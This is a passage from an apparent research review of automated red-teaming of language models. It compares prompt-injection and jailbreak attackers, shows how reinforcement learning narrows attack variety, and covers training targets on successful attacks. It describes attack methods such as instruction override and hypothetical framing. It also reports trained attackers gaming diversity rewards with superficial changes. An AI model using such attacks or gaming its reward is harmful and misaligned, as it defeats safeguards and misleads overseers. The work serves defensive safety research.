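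With four methods, the index can't exceed 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so it isn't comparable with an index from a list of forty. The index is also biased downwards in small samples, because a vulnerability can be paired with itself. ASPIRE corrects this by drawing two different vulnerabilities, which raises the first attacker's score from 0.465 to 0.489.

For injection methods, the index was between 0.66 and 0.68 for all four attacker models, about the value it would have if three of the six listed methods were equally common and the others were never used. For consequences, the index was 0.74 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker but 0.48 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose successes were concentrated on fewer kinds of harm.

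The short list of methods is also why none of the three defences described earlier reduced the number of working methods below six. A defence could block most versions of a method without changing the count, as long as one version still worked.

### Success against coverage

The team ran ASPIRE with the Exploit expert alone, with the Explore expert alone, and with both to test what each kind of search contributes.

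| Experts | Success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploiting had a slightly higher success rate than exploring but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. If both versions ran the same number of tests, the Exploit expert had nearly four times as many successes per vulnerability found, so most of its successes repeated something already known. This was partly a result of the design, because the Exploit expert on its own could use only the candidates the system had listed before testing began.

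AutoPI shows a similar trade-off in a larger experiment. With the same 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting the fixed injection broke 67.0% of scenarios and covered 20 techniques, while the list with refinement broke 42.9% and covered 31. Almost all successful rewrites (99%) kept at least one technique from the original text. Rewriting had covered all 20 of its techniques by the hundredth attempt, and later attempts added successes but no new techniques. The list had covered 24 techniques by that point, and later attempts added more.

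This differs from the model in the discussion of planners, where spreading the messages over ten approaches beat repeating one, because that model assumed that the attacker can't tell in advance which approaches might work. AutoPI started from an approach with a known record, since the fixed injection that AgentDojo's designers wrote for their own scenarios had broken 98 of them at the first attempt.

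Rewriting loses its advantage without a good starting point. On IPI Arena, the same injection broke none of the 41 scenarios. Rewriting it for up to 529 attempts broke 12, while the list with refinement broke 14. That difference is too small to show that the list was better, but rewriting no longer had the large lead it had on AgentDojo.

A team can get both success and coverage by combining attack methods, but this can cost more. AutoPI's two strategies together succeeded in 70.6% of AgentDojo's scenarios and covered 32 techniques, at 1.75 times the cost of the list with refinement. In ASPIRE, the two experts together had higher success and coverage than either one alone, though they may also have run more tests.

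Stopping early causes some of the trade-off. AutoPI stops searching a scenario at the first success, so the order of its technique list affects which techniques get credit. The researchers put the techniques they thought most likely to work first and most of those that disguise the text near the end, so an easy scenario rarely tests the later techniques. A team that cares more about coverage could keep going after each success, as X-Teaming's published algorithm does with its ten plans.

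### Who writes the list

Damianakis and Psounis wrote both the PIATLAS taxonomy and the attacker that does best on it. They checked the labels and the number of successes, but those checks can't test the taxonomy itself. The labellers looked only for sub-techniques in PIATLAS, so a rival attacker that found a method missing from it would have earned no credit, or credit for the listed technique that looked closest. The researchers acknowledge in *AutoPI* that another taxonomy would give different coverage values, but they have not yet run their attacker with one.

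Measured coverage also depends on how finely the list divides attacks. AutoPI, PIMiner and CtH each cover all six of PIATLAS's classes, so class coverage doesn't distinguish them. But AutoPI covers 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques, while PIMiner covers 65% and 36%.

The way a list divides attacks into techniques also determines how much each kind of attack counts. PIATLAS has eight techniques that make the text harder to read and three that control the form of the reply. An attacker that masters the first group gets more than twice as much credit as one that masters the second, although nobody has shown that the first group is more dangerous. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem with their grid and leave a study of other taxonomies to future work.

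Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. PIATLAS covers only the text of an injection, and AutoPI doesn't search for strings that look meaningless to people but still influence a model. AutoPI also tries one sub-technique at a time, whereas the typical human-written injection combines three techniques from two classes. There are 8,646 possible pairs of sub-techniques and 374,660 sets of three, so a search can try only a small fraction of them. Covering 31 of 34 techniques one at a time doesn't show how the target responds to combinations.

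Coverage can also look better than it is because a technique counts as covered if it worked in just one of the 949 AgentDojo scenarios. The umbrella shop's developers might read "31 of 34" as evidence that most techniques threaten their assistant, even though some of them worked only once, against a different agent.

A public list at least lets other researchers check these choices. According to *AutoPI*, companies that develop frontier models tend to judge variety by inspection or use unpublished lists of strategies, so outsiders can't compare their attackers. But coverage can also change when a public list is revised. If the next edition of PIATLAS has 40 techniques and AutoPI still succeeds with the same 31, its coverage will fall from 91% to 78% even though neither the attacker nor the target has changed.

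## What happens to variety when the attacker is trained

Most of the planners described so far are ordinary language models following instructions, so running them for longer doesn't change the models. Some teams instead train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards attacks that work and makes similar ones more likely. This raises the success rate a lot but tends to make the attacks more alike. In an early example from 2022, the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained used the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions. CtH, whose reward didn't include variety, covered fewer techniques than its three rivals for the same number of successful attacks.

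Trained attackers usually have no separate planner. One model picks the method and words the message, so the reward changes both at once.

### Why rewarding success narrows the attacker

Several of these teams use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attempts at one test behaviour. In the simplest version, each attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

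advantage = (reward for the attempt − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the attacker makes 16 attempts to get the umbrella shop's discount code. In eight, it asks about past promotions, and three of those succeed. In the other eight, it uses a crossword clue, and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The advantages of the promotion attempts add up to about 2.3, and those of the crossword attempts to about −2.3.

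The update therefore makes crossword clues rarer, even though one of them got the code. The shop's developers would want to know about that second weakness, but the calculation counts crossword clues only as a below-average method.

After enough updates, nearly all 16 attempts will ask about past promotions. A method that no longer appears among the attempts can't earn an advantage, so it is unlikely to come back. Even when two methods are equally good, one can become more common by chance, because lucky results in one group give it more of the attempts in the next.

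Perfect success doesn't reverse the process, because if all 16 attempts ask about past promotions and all succeed, every advantage is 0 and the attacker doesn't change. The same happens if all 16 fail. Yin and colleagues report that two earlier trained attackers never succeeded against the frontier models they attacked, and so had no reward to learn from.

GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the untrained model, which should preserve some of that model's variety. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, removed the penalty because it slowed learning and limited success. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, kept it with a weight of 0.1, but their attacker still became less varied. A larger weight might preserve more variety but reduce success.

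### Measuring the loss in three training runs

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, aimed to reproduce the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported and to measure it after every update. Each of the three runs trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker against Phi-4-mini, a smaller open model. Each of the twelve rounds consisted of two attacker updates and one target update, which taught the target to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had just given.

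For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 behaviours from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. HarmBench's classifier judged each attack, and the reward was 1 or 0. The attacker's instructions suggested no strategies.

After each update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks on each of 26 other behaviours. Tava tested these against the original target, so that changes in the target wouldn't affect the results.

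#### The retention ratio

Tava's measure, Attack Diversity Retention, is the share of the untrained attacker's spread that remains after training:

retention ratio = sum of *d* over all behaviours after training ÷ sum of *d* over the same behaviours before training

Let *d* be the mean pairwise distance between the attacker's eight attacks on one behaviour. Suppose training lowers *d* from 0.30 to 0.15 for the discount code and from 0.20 to 0.15 for the staff rota. The ratio is the sum of the distances after training divided by the sum before, which is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. A ratio above 1 means the attacks have become more spread out.

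The ratio compares attacks only within a behaviour, so an attacker can't raise it by covering more subjects. Dividing by the untrained attacker's distances also removes some of the dependence on the encoder, which makes the ratio easier to interpret than a raw distance.

Before training, Tava decided to count variety as reduced if the ratio and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective, meaning that first-attempt success was at least ten points above its starting level. First-attempt success is the share of the 26 behaviours on which the first of the eight attacks worked. The table shows Tava's checks after every fourth round.

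| Round | Run | Retention ratio | Ratio matched for length | First-attempt success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.29 | 4% → 42% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0% → 4% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0% → 35% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 4% → 92% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0% → 38% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0% → 58% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% → 85% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% → 58% |
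| 12 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% → 77% |

No run met the criterion at round 4 or 8, and all three met it at round 12. By then the attackers had lost 37–39% of their original spread while becoming far more successful. The share of near-copies (cosine similarity above 0.95) rose from at most 4.5% to 13–21%. Most attacks were therefore still distinct texts, but they were more similar than before.

Variety rose early in both runs before it narrowed. In run 1, the ratio reached 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second. A team that measured variety only at the start of training could conclude that training increases it.

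Over the 24 updates, the ratio fell as success rose, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. But the ratio correlated just as strongly with the number of updates, at about −0.9, so the data can't show whether success itself causes the narrowing.

#### The effect of length

The retention ratio can fall even if the attacker keeps all its methods, because the embeddings of longer attacks are closer together. For the untrained attackers, the mean distance between embeddings was 0.24 to 0.26 in the shortest third of attack pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 in the longest third. By the end of training, the average attack was 1.9 times as long as at the start in run 1, 1.2 times in run 2 and 2.1 times in run 3.

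Tava therefore sorted the pairs into three length bands and compared trained with untrained attacks within each band. The final ratios rose to between 0.68 and 0.72, so length explains about a fifth of the measured loss. The upper ends of the new confidence intervals all lie between 0.75 and 1, so no run would have met the criterion on this measure, though the intervals still indicate some loss in every run.

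The correction is incomplete because the longest band has no upper limit, so attacks of 250 and 430 characters can share it. In runs 1 and 3, that band contained at least 92% of the trained pairs from the eleventh update on. Run 2 is better evidence because its attacks grew least, yet its ratio still fell as far as in the other runs.

#### A different favourite method

Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven families, each with a short description, by assigning each attack to the family whose description was closest in embedding space. The table pools the three runs. The last row shows the effective number of families, calculated from the shares in the same way as for the STAR clusters.

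| Family | Untrained attacker | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing (fiction or a thought experiment) | 0% | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Format transformation (asking for the content in another form) | 65.0% | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Contextual manipulation (an innocent-looking backstory) | 0% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Instruction override (telling the target to ignore its rules) | 30.0% | 16.8% | 7.7% |
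| Three other families | 5.0% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 541 | 5,616 |
| Effective number of families | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

Hypothetical framing rose from 14.4% to 63.2% of successful attacks during training. Format transformation had supplied more than half of the early successes, so training mostly replaced one dominant family of attacks with another. The effective number of families fell modestly, from 3.8 to 3.0.

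The three runs also ended with different mixes of attacks. By the last update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes in run 1, 63% in run 2 and 32% in run 3, where three other families each accounted for between 17% and 30%. Yet runs 1 and 3 had almost identical retention ratios, possibly because run 3's attacker used several methods overall but only one or two for each behaviour.

The family labels aren't independent evidence of narrowing, because they come from the same encoder as the distances. Each attack also gets only one label, even if it combines several methods. Nobody labelled the attacks by hand, and Tava notes that the classifier's bias toward certain labels may have contributed to the shift. Attack length doesn't seem to explain the shift, since the share of hypothetical framing rose from 11–16% to 62–70% in every length band.

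#### Stopping after seeing the results

Tava ended training partly for budget reasons, but only after the twenty-second update had put all three confidence intervals below 0.75. The original plan didn't include this decision, and it probably makes the result look stronger than it is. The ratio moved up and down during training. In run 1, it rose from 0.66 at update 16 to 0.83 at update 18 before falling again, so stopping at update 18 would have given a weaker finding. The final checks came after the decision, but between 47% and 74% of the attacks in them also appeared in the preceding measurement.

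The overall decline is probably real, since it also appears in the larger sets of training attacks, where the average distance in the last three updates was 66% to 69% of its initial value. The exact level is less certain. The experiment also had no comparison run with a fixed target, so it can't separate the effect of training the attacker from the effect of training both models together.

### Variety in wording and variety in method

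The earlier experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues used a richer reward than Tava's. GPT-4.1 scored the target's reply for relevance, harm and detail, and also scored the attacker's own message for staying on the goal and following its instructions. The best attacker, which could use up to five turns in testing, reached 90% on AdvBench and 91% on HarmBench against GPT-4.1. The untrained model with the same instructions reached 59% and 60%.

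The team found that training narrowed the attacks to a few framings. They tried two remedies that act on the attacker's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next word is. The first, adapted from a method in *PISmith* (2026) for learning from rare successes, adds a bonus when the entropy of the opening words falls too low. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, rescales the training updates so that entropy changes little. The table compares three attackers after 200 training steps, with eight attacks per AdvBench behaviour.

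| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy-flow optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next word | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Word overlap between attacks (Self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus made attacks slightly more varied on both measures but lowered success by about ten points. It was also hard to tune, because raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker's text incoherent. The second remedy had almost no effect.

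When the team read the attacks, they found that the entropy bonus had mostly changed surface details. In the umbrella shop example, an attacker that had always asked for help with a novel about a shop might now ask for help with a documentary or a training course about one, but each version puts the same request inside a harmless-looking project. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacks stay similar because the reward favours whatever framing works reliably, and that a remedy has to reward new strategies instead of new words.

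The table compares only trained attackers, so it can't show how much variety training removed. Tava's comparison with the untrained model is better evidence of that.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, giving the attacker several sets of strategy instructions during training instead of one. That would do part of a planner's job, because something outside the attacker would choose the method.

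### Rewards that attackers can game

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attacker that makes a series of attempts and earns a reward for differing from its earlier ones. On prompt injection, this training raised variety nearly to the level of one-shot prompting. Attackers that were told to vary their attempts, but weren't trained with the reward over several steps, didn't become more varied from one attempt to the next.

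When Wen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer, an attacker for prompt injection, on a reward of 1 or 0, it usually ended up applying one pattern to every goal. Different training runs produced different patterns, so training several attackers separately would be a simple way to restore some variety, though it would take a lot of compute.

The team then added rewards for variety within a single attacker. In the table, every measure except the success rate is a similarity, so lower values mean more variety. The last similarity column is GPT-4o-mini's judgment of how alike the attacks are.

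| Added reward | Word overlap (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a judge model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Low embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Low similarity according to the judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Low word overlap and low embedding similarity | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

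Most of these rewards increased measured variety while barely reducing attack success. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found much the same strategy throughout. The attacker varied its capital letters and phrasing under the word-overlap reward, and put an unrelated random question before the same request under the embedding reward. In the umbrella shop example, one message might begin with a question about owls and the next with one about lighthouses, but both would ask for the code in the same way.

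Checking with a second measure catches some of this. The attacker trained on word overlap reduced that overlap to 0.02, but its embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Training on the judge model's verdict did not improve embedding similarity. But the attacker trained on embeddings improved on every measure in the table, including the judge's, so only reading the attacks revealed the problem.

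This also affects how to interpret the distances and clusters in earlier sections. Untrained planners aren't rewarded for inserting owls and lighthouses, so embedding distances are less misleading for them. When distance is part of the reward, a high distance is much weaker evidence of variety.

### Making old attacks stop paying

A team can also change the target so that old attacks stop working, instead of rewarding the attacker for new ones. In the umbrella shop example, the developers would retrain the assistant once the attacker settled on questions about past promotions. Those questions would no longer earn a reward, so the attacker would have to find a different attack.

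#### Self-play at OpenAI

OpenAI used a version of this idea on a very large scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), training an attacker against a varied population of target models that were learning at the same time. In each step, the system picks a task, a target model and a place where the attacker may plant text. The attacker tries out attacks on the target, revises them and submits one. An invalid attack, such as one that edits something a real attacker couldn't reach, earns no reward. The attacker's reward depends on making the target fail, and the target's depends on resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

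Variety is one of the team's stated goals. They want an attacker that can produce different kinds of attack even for the same goal, because a single attacker could then supply useful training data for a long time. They expect that as the targets improve, the attacker will have to find stronger and more diverse attacks, and that using a population of targets will stop it from exploiting the quirks of one model.

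GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than human red teamers on tasks from a 2025 prompt injection competition, and it found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It could have achieved these success rates even if most of its attacks used a few strategies. Yin and colleagues point out that OpenAI has released neither the model nor its training details, so outsiders can't measure the variety of its attacks.

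In Tava, variety fell even though the target kept learning. The target may have learned too slowly. The attacker's success rate against the current target rose from about 4% in the first three updates to about 40% in the last three, so the attacks it used most kept working.

#### Retraining the target and resetting the attacker

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) periodically fine-tune the target to refuse the attacks collected so far. They then reset the attacker to its untrained state and clear its record of past attempts, so that it doesn't carry over tendencies it learned in earlier rounds. They keep the collected attacks from every round in a separate store.

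The team added this procedure to GFlowNets, which is already designed to sample attacks in proportion to their reward. On its own, GFlowNets still produced only a few easy kinds of attack. In the paper's examples, all its prompts were about finding out where someone lives, while prompts from the new procedure also covered violence and hate.

The researchers tested each method's attacks on a model that had been safety-trained on the other method's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model trained on GFlowNets' prompts, while GFlowNets succeeded only 0.07% of the time against the model trained on Active Attacks' prompts. Yun and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio is that large mostly because the denominator is close to zero, so the 31-point gap is more informative. The results suggest that Active Attacks found most of the attacks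 GFlowNets found, and many others. The procedure added only 6% to the computation.

The attacker chooses its own subjects, and the team measures variety by harm category, so an attacker could score well by asking plain questions about many subjects without varying its methods. A team that needs twelve ways to get one discount code would need a different test. The procedure also requires a target that the team can retrain, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. A team could retrain an open substitute instead, but the resulting attacks might not work on the real target.

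### Rewarding rare strategies among attacks that work

In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to design a diversity reward that is harder to satisfy with superficial changes. Their attacker writes all the messages of a multi-turn attack at once. As before, GRPO compares a group of these attacks on the same behaviour, but with three additional rules.

First, an attack can earn credit for variety only if a judge scores its effectiveness above a threshold, so unusual attacks that fail get no extra credit.

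The second is a reward for rare strategies. A judge model labels each message with strategies from a fixed list. If *p*ₖ is the share of an attack's labels that belong to strategy *k*, and *q*ₖ is the average share among effective attacks in the group, then

strategy reward = −(sum of *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ) + 0.3 × (sum of *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

Suppose that, among the effective attacks on the umbrella shop, past promotions have an average share of 70% and crossword clues 10%. An attack that uses only past promotions earns −ln 0.7, or 0.36, while one that uses only crossword clues earns −ln 0.1, or 2.30. An attack split equally between the two earns 1.33 from the first part and loses 0.21 in the second, for a total of 1.12. The attacker can therefore gain by adding a rarely used strategy to one or two messages while keeping the one that works.

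The third rule rewards rare ways of carrying out a strategy, because an attacker could use many strategies and still open every conversation with the same persona. The reward measures how far an attack's embedding is from those of other attacks in its group and attacks from earlier training steps. The researchers first remove the goal from the embeddings with LEACE, which serves the same purpose as goal masking but works on the embeddings instead of the text.

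#### Why the goal has to come out

Song and colleagues justify that step with an experiment much like the encoder test suggested earlier, in which each text combines a known strategy with a known goal. They used 50 goals, two lists of strategies and two modern encoders. With one list and one encoder, attacks that shared both goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.717. The average was 0.649 when only the strategy differed and 0.347 when only the goal differed. The other combinations of list and encoder gave the same pattern. With these encoders, changing the goal therefore lowers similarity several times more than changing the strategy.

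#### What the reward achieved

The table compares CoFiBreak with three other attackers on AdvBench. SEMA is a trained attacker with no reward for variety, and CoFiBreak adopts its success reward. TROJail is also a trained attacker, and X-Teaming is the planner-based system described earlier. Distances are averaged within each behaviour and shown before and after removing the goal. Success is the share of behaviours on which at least one of ten attacks worked against Llama-3.1-8B, the model CoFiBreak trained on.

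| Attacker | Distance, goal left in | Distance, goal removed | Success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 0.103 | 0.143 | 97.1% |
| TROJail | 0.243 | 0.350 | 65.8% |
| X-Teaming | 0.267 | 0.212 | 90.4% |
| CoFiBreak | 0.274 | 0.344 | 98.8% |

SEMA's attacks are by far the most alike on both measures, as we would expect when the reward is for success alone. TROJail is a partial exception. Song and colleagues say it also mostly optimised success, and its attacks were less alike than SEMA's, but it was much less successful than the others.

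CoFiBreak is much more varied than SEMA and slightly more successful. It is almost equal to X-Teaming in variety when the goal is left in, at 0.274 and 0.267 respectively. CoFiBreak leads clearly only when the goal is removed, and this measure is close to what its training rewards.

The strategy counts are therefore more useful. Song and colleagues labelled the successful HarmBench attacks using a list of 397 fine-grained strategies not used in training. At equal numbers of successes, CoFiBreak used between 1.6 and 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most common strategies differed between target models, so an attacker that uses few strategies could make one model look safer than it is.

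More varied attacks didn't always succeed more often on new targets. Without further training, CoFiBreak's attacks succeeded on 71.0% of AdvBench behaviours against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 24.4% for SEMA. Against GPT-5-mini, SEMA succeeded on 26.9% and CoFiBreak on 20.0%.

#### What each rule contributes

The team removed parts of the reward one at a time and ran five attacks on each of 30 HarmBench behaviours. The distances here are measured with the goal included.

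| Version | Share of single attacks that worked | Behaviours broken, out of 30 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 28 | 0.259 |
| No reward for rare strategies | 57.3% | 27 | 0.235 |
| No reward for rare realisations | 60.0% | 28 | 0.177 |
| No removal of the goal | 70.7% | 30 | 0.220 |
| No effectiveness threshold | 41.3% | 26 | 0.321 |

Setting the threshold to zero produced the most varied attacks, but far more of them failed. Any diversity score that includes failed attacks has this weakness, because an attacker can raise the score with attacks that don't work. With five attempts per behaviour, the attacker succeeded on only two fewer behaviours, which could be chance.

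Most of the gain in embedding distance came from rewarding rare realisations, the part of the reward most like the embedding reward that RL-Hammer gamed. Removing the reward for rare strategies changed the distance less, but distance is a poor test of that reward because the encoders respond so weakly to strategy.

The effectiveness threshold wouldn't stop an attacker from putting an irrelevant question about owls in front of an attack, since the attack can still succeed. The strategy labels are a better safeguard, because the added question shouldn't count as a new strategy. But the labels are assigned automatically, and RL-Hammer's attacker reduced a judge model's similarity score to almost zero without changing its approach. Counting the strategies by hand in a few hundred of CoFiBreak's attacks would be a more reliable check.

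The fixed list of strategies used for the reward also can't take in new strategies as they emerge, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. A method missing from the list therefore earns no strategy reward, however rare it is. The reward for rare realisations could still favour such a method if its wording were unusual enough.

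## Whether training on more varied attacks makes a model more robust

A diversity score should predict something that matters to a developer, such as how well training on the attacks protects the target model. If training on a varied set of attacks teaches the target to resist methods it hasn't seen in training, and a narrow set of the same size doesn't, the variety is more than superficial. An attacker can raise its distance score by replacing owls with lighthouses in its prompts, but training on those prompts doesn't teach the target to resist attacks that use crossword clues.

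*Jailbroken* (2023) gives an early example of narrow training. It reports evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The model refused the role-play attacks and even a harmless role-play request used as a control, but for every prompt at least one of the other attacks worked.

### From successful attacks to training data

Developers usually start with a conversation in which the attack succeeded, replace the harmful reply with a refusal, and fine-tune the target on the corrected conversation. In the umbrella shop example, the corrected conversation would end with the assistant declining to give the discount code. Developers also mix in ordinary conversations, since a model trained only on refusals might start refusing to help customers who just want an umbrella.

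Two sets of multi-turn attacks made this way allow a first comparison. According to *X-Boundary* (2025), SafeMTData takes its harmful requests from an earlier defence's training data, filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench. ActorAttack generated the conversations, and each ends in a refusal. For XGuard-Train, Rahman and colleagues sampled 10,000 harmful behaviours in 13 risk categories from a public collection and ran X-Teaming on them, which produced 30,000 conversations. Conversations in both sets average just over five turns.

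### XGuard-Train against SafeMTData

The team fine-tuned three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The first used only Tulu-Mix, a general set of training conversations. The second added SafeMTData, and the third added 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with two columns for X-Teaming against Llama because the figures in the paper's text and results table differ.

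| Training data | Llama, X-Teaming (text) | Llama, X-Teaming (table) | Llama, ActorAttack | Qwen, X-Teaming | Qwen, ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-Mix only | 80.5 | 80.5 | 44.0 | 79.2 | 21.4 |
| With SafeMTData | 49.1 | 93.7* | 8.9 | 77.4 | 8.8 |
| With XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 52.2* | 18.9 | 40.9 | 18.2 |

The paper's asterisks mark runs at the larger budget that the team also used against the Claude models. The 80.5% baseline has no asterisk. The text doesn't state a budget for 49.1% and 22.6%, but they probably come from runs at the standard budget. These two figures clearly belong together, because averaging them with the ActorAttack results gives the 29.0% and 20.8% in the text, and the relative difference between those averages is the 28.3% improvement claimed in the introduction.

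So 93.7% can be compared with 52.2%, and 49.1% with 22.6%. The 80.5% baseline is probably comparable to the second pair. If it were compared with 93.7%, it would look as if SafeMTData made Llama easier to break, but the extra attempts could explain the whole rise. None of the Qwen figures has an asterisk, so they can be compared with one another.

At either budget, XGuard-Train gave better protection against X-Teaming and SafeMTData gave better protection against ActorAttack, so each set did better against the attacker that generated it. Rahman and colleagues say that SafeMTData is probably over-optimised for ActorAttack, but the same reasoning applies to XGuard-Train and X-Teaming. The average improvement of 28.3% depends on the choice of these two attackers and on weighting them equally.

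The results against the other set's attacker are more telling. On Qwen, both sets had little effect. SafeMTData lowered X-Teaming's success by about two points, and XGuard-Train lowered ActorAttack's by about three points, or five behaviours out of 159. The effects were much larger on Llama, where XGuard-Train cut ActorAttack's success by 25 points and SafeMTData cut X-Teaming's by 31, if the text figures are from the standard budget. The more varied set therefore had no consistent advantage against an unfamiliar attacker.

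Results for the older Llama-3-8B, in a separate table of the same paper, are also mixed. X-Teaming succeeded on 85.5% of behaviours against the original model and 91.8% against one trained on SafeMTData, so training on that narrow set gave no protection against it. But Crescendo's success rate fell from 60% to 12%, even though Crescendo wasn't used to write any of SafeMTData. Crescendo's code wasn't public, so the team may have taken those two figures from earlier work that used a different trained model.

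#### Different amounts of data

The model trained on XGuard-Train also had about five to nine times as many attacks to learn from. It was trained on 14,000 conversations, while SafeMTData contains roughly 1,500 to 3,000. That range is an estimate, because the paper describes the full XGuard-Train dataset as 20 times larger than SafeMTData in one place and ten times larger in another.

The share of attacks in the training mix can also vary. *X-Boundary* combined one part multi-turn attacks with two parts ordinary instruction data. *TRACE* (2026), which rebuilt the XGuard-trained Llama, used 20,000 conversations from XGuard-Train and 10,000 from Tulu-Mix, the reverse proportion.

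Something also seems to have gone wrong when the team trained Qwen on SafeMTData. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 70% to 33%, whereas Llama's fell by only two points. The Qwen run may therefore be a poor test of SafeMTData.

### Comparisons at a fixed size

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) cut every training set to 3,000 examples so that all the sets were the same size. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each set and had GPT-4o-mini score the replies to several benchmarks for harm. Their attack success rate is the share of replies that got the highest harm score, not the share of harmful behaviours that attackers could elicit over many attempts.

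Their results allow a direct test of one diversity score, because they report the word overlap (Self-BLEU) of each full set. Lower values mean more variety. Four of the sets came without replies, so the team generated replies for all four in the same way.

| Training set | Word overlap | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 25% | 19% |
| AART | 0.13 | 15% | 10% | 2% |
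| AttaQ | 0.08 | 19% | 7% | 1% |
| WildBreak | 0.05 | 14% | 7% | 9% |
| WildChat | 0.04 | 29% | 20% | 7% |

AART repeats its words the most and WildChat the least, yet the model trained on AART was harder to attack than the one trained on WildChat on all three benchmarks. WildChat had the best word-diversity score but was the worst or second-worst training set on every benchmark. Four sets are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in much besides wording.

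#### One tactic or six

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues made three sets by rewriting the same sample of harmful requests. The first set used only a change of tense, the second used only an automated rewriting method called ReNeLLM, and the third used a mix of six methods that included both.

| Test | Untrained | Change of tense | ReNeLLM | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, rewritten with personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
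| XSTest, rewritten with a change of tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailBreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |

The mix was best, or tied for best, on all seven tests. This is the clearest evidence here that variety helps at a fixed size, but the largest gap, a 27-point lead on AdvBench, is misleading. That test used persona rewriting, which was one of the mix's six methods, and the other two models hadn't trained on it. On collections of other people's jailbreaks, the mix beat the better single method by only six points (DAN) and five points (JailBreakV).

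The mix may also have helped partly because its examples targeted weaknesses the model had. In the XSTest row, the model trained only on changes of tense did worse on that method than the model trained on the mix (12% against 3%), despite having the most practice with it. The mixed set came from a pipeline that kept a rewritten request only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Wu and colleagues then trained. The paper describes no such filter for the two single-method sets.

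The team also tested variety in wording and subject. They made two low-variety sets of 3,000 requests, one by rewriting requests in simpler words and one by selecting requests that shared many words. Models trained on these sets had attack success rates of 27% and 23% on AdvBench, compared with 14% for the original set. These results seem to contradict the evidence that varied wording is superficial, but selecting requests that share words could also have reduced the range of harms, because such requests often share a subject. In a separate test, training on only two of 14 kinds of harm made a model safer overall, as did training on all 14, but the model trained on two kinds was somewhat better at refusing those two and worse at refusing the rest.

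### A reward for strategies the dictionary can't explain

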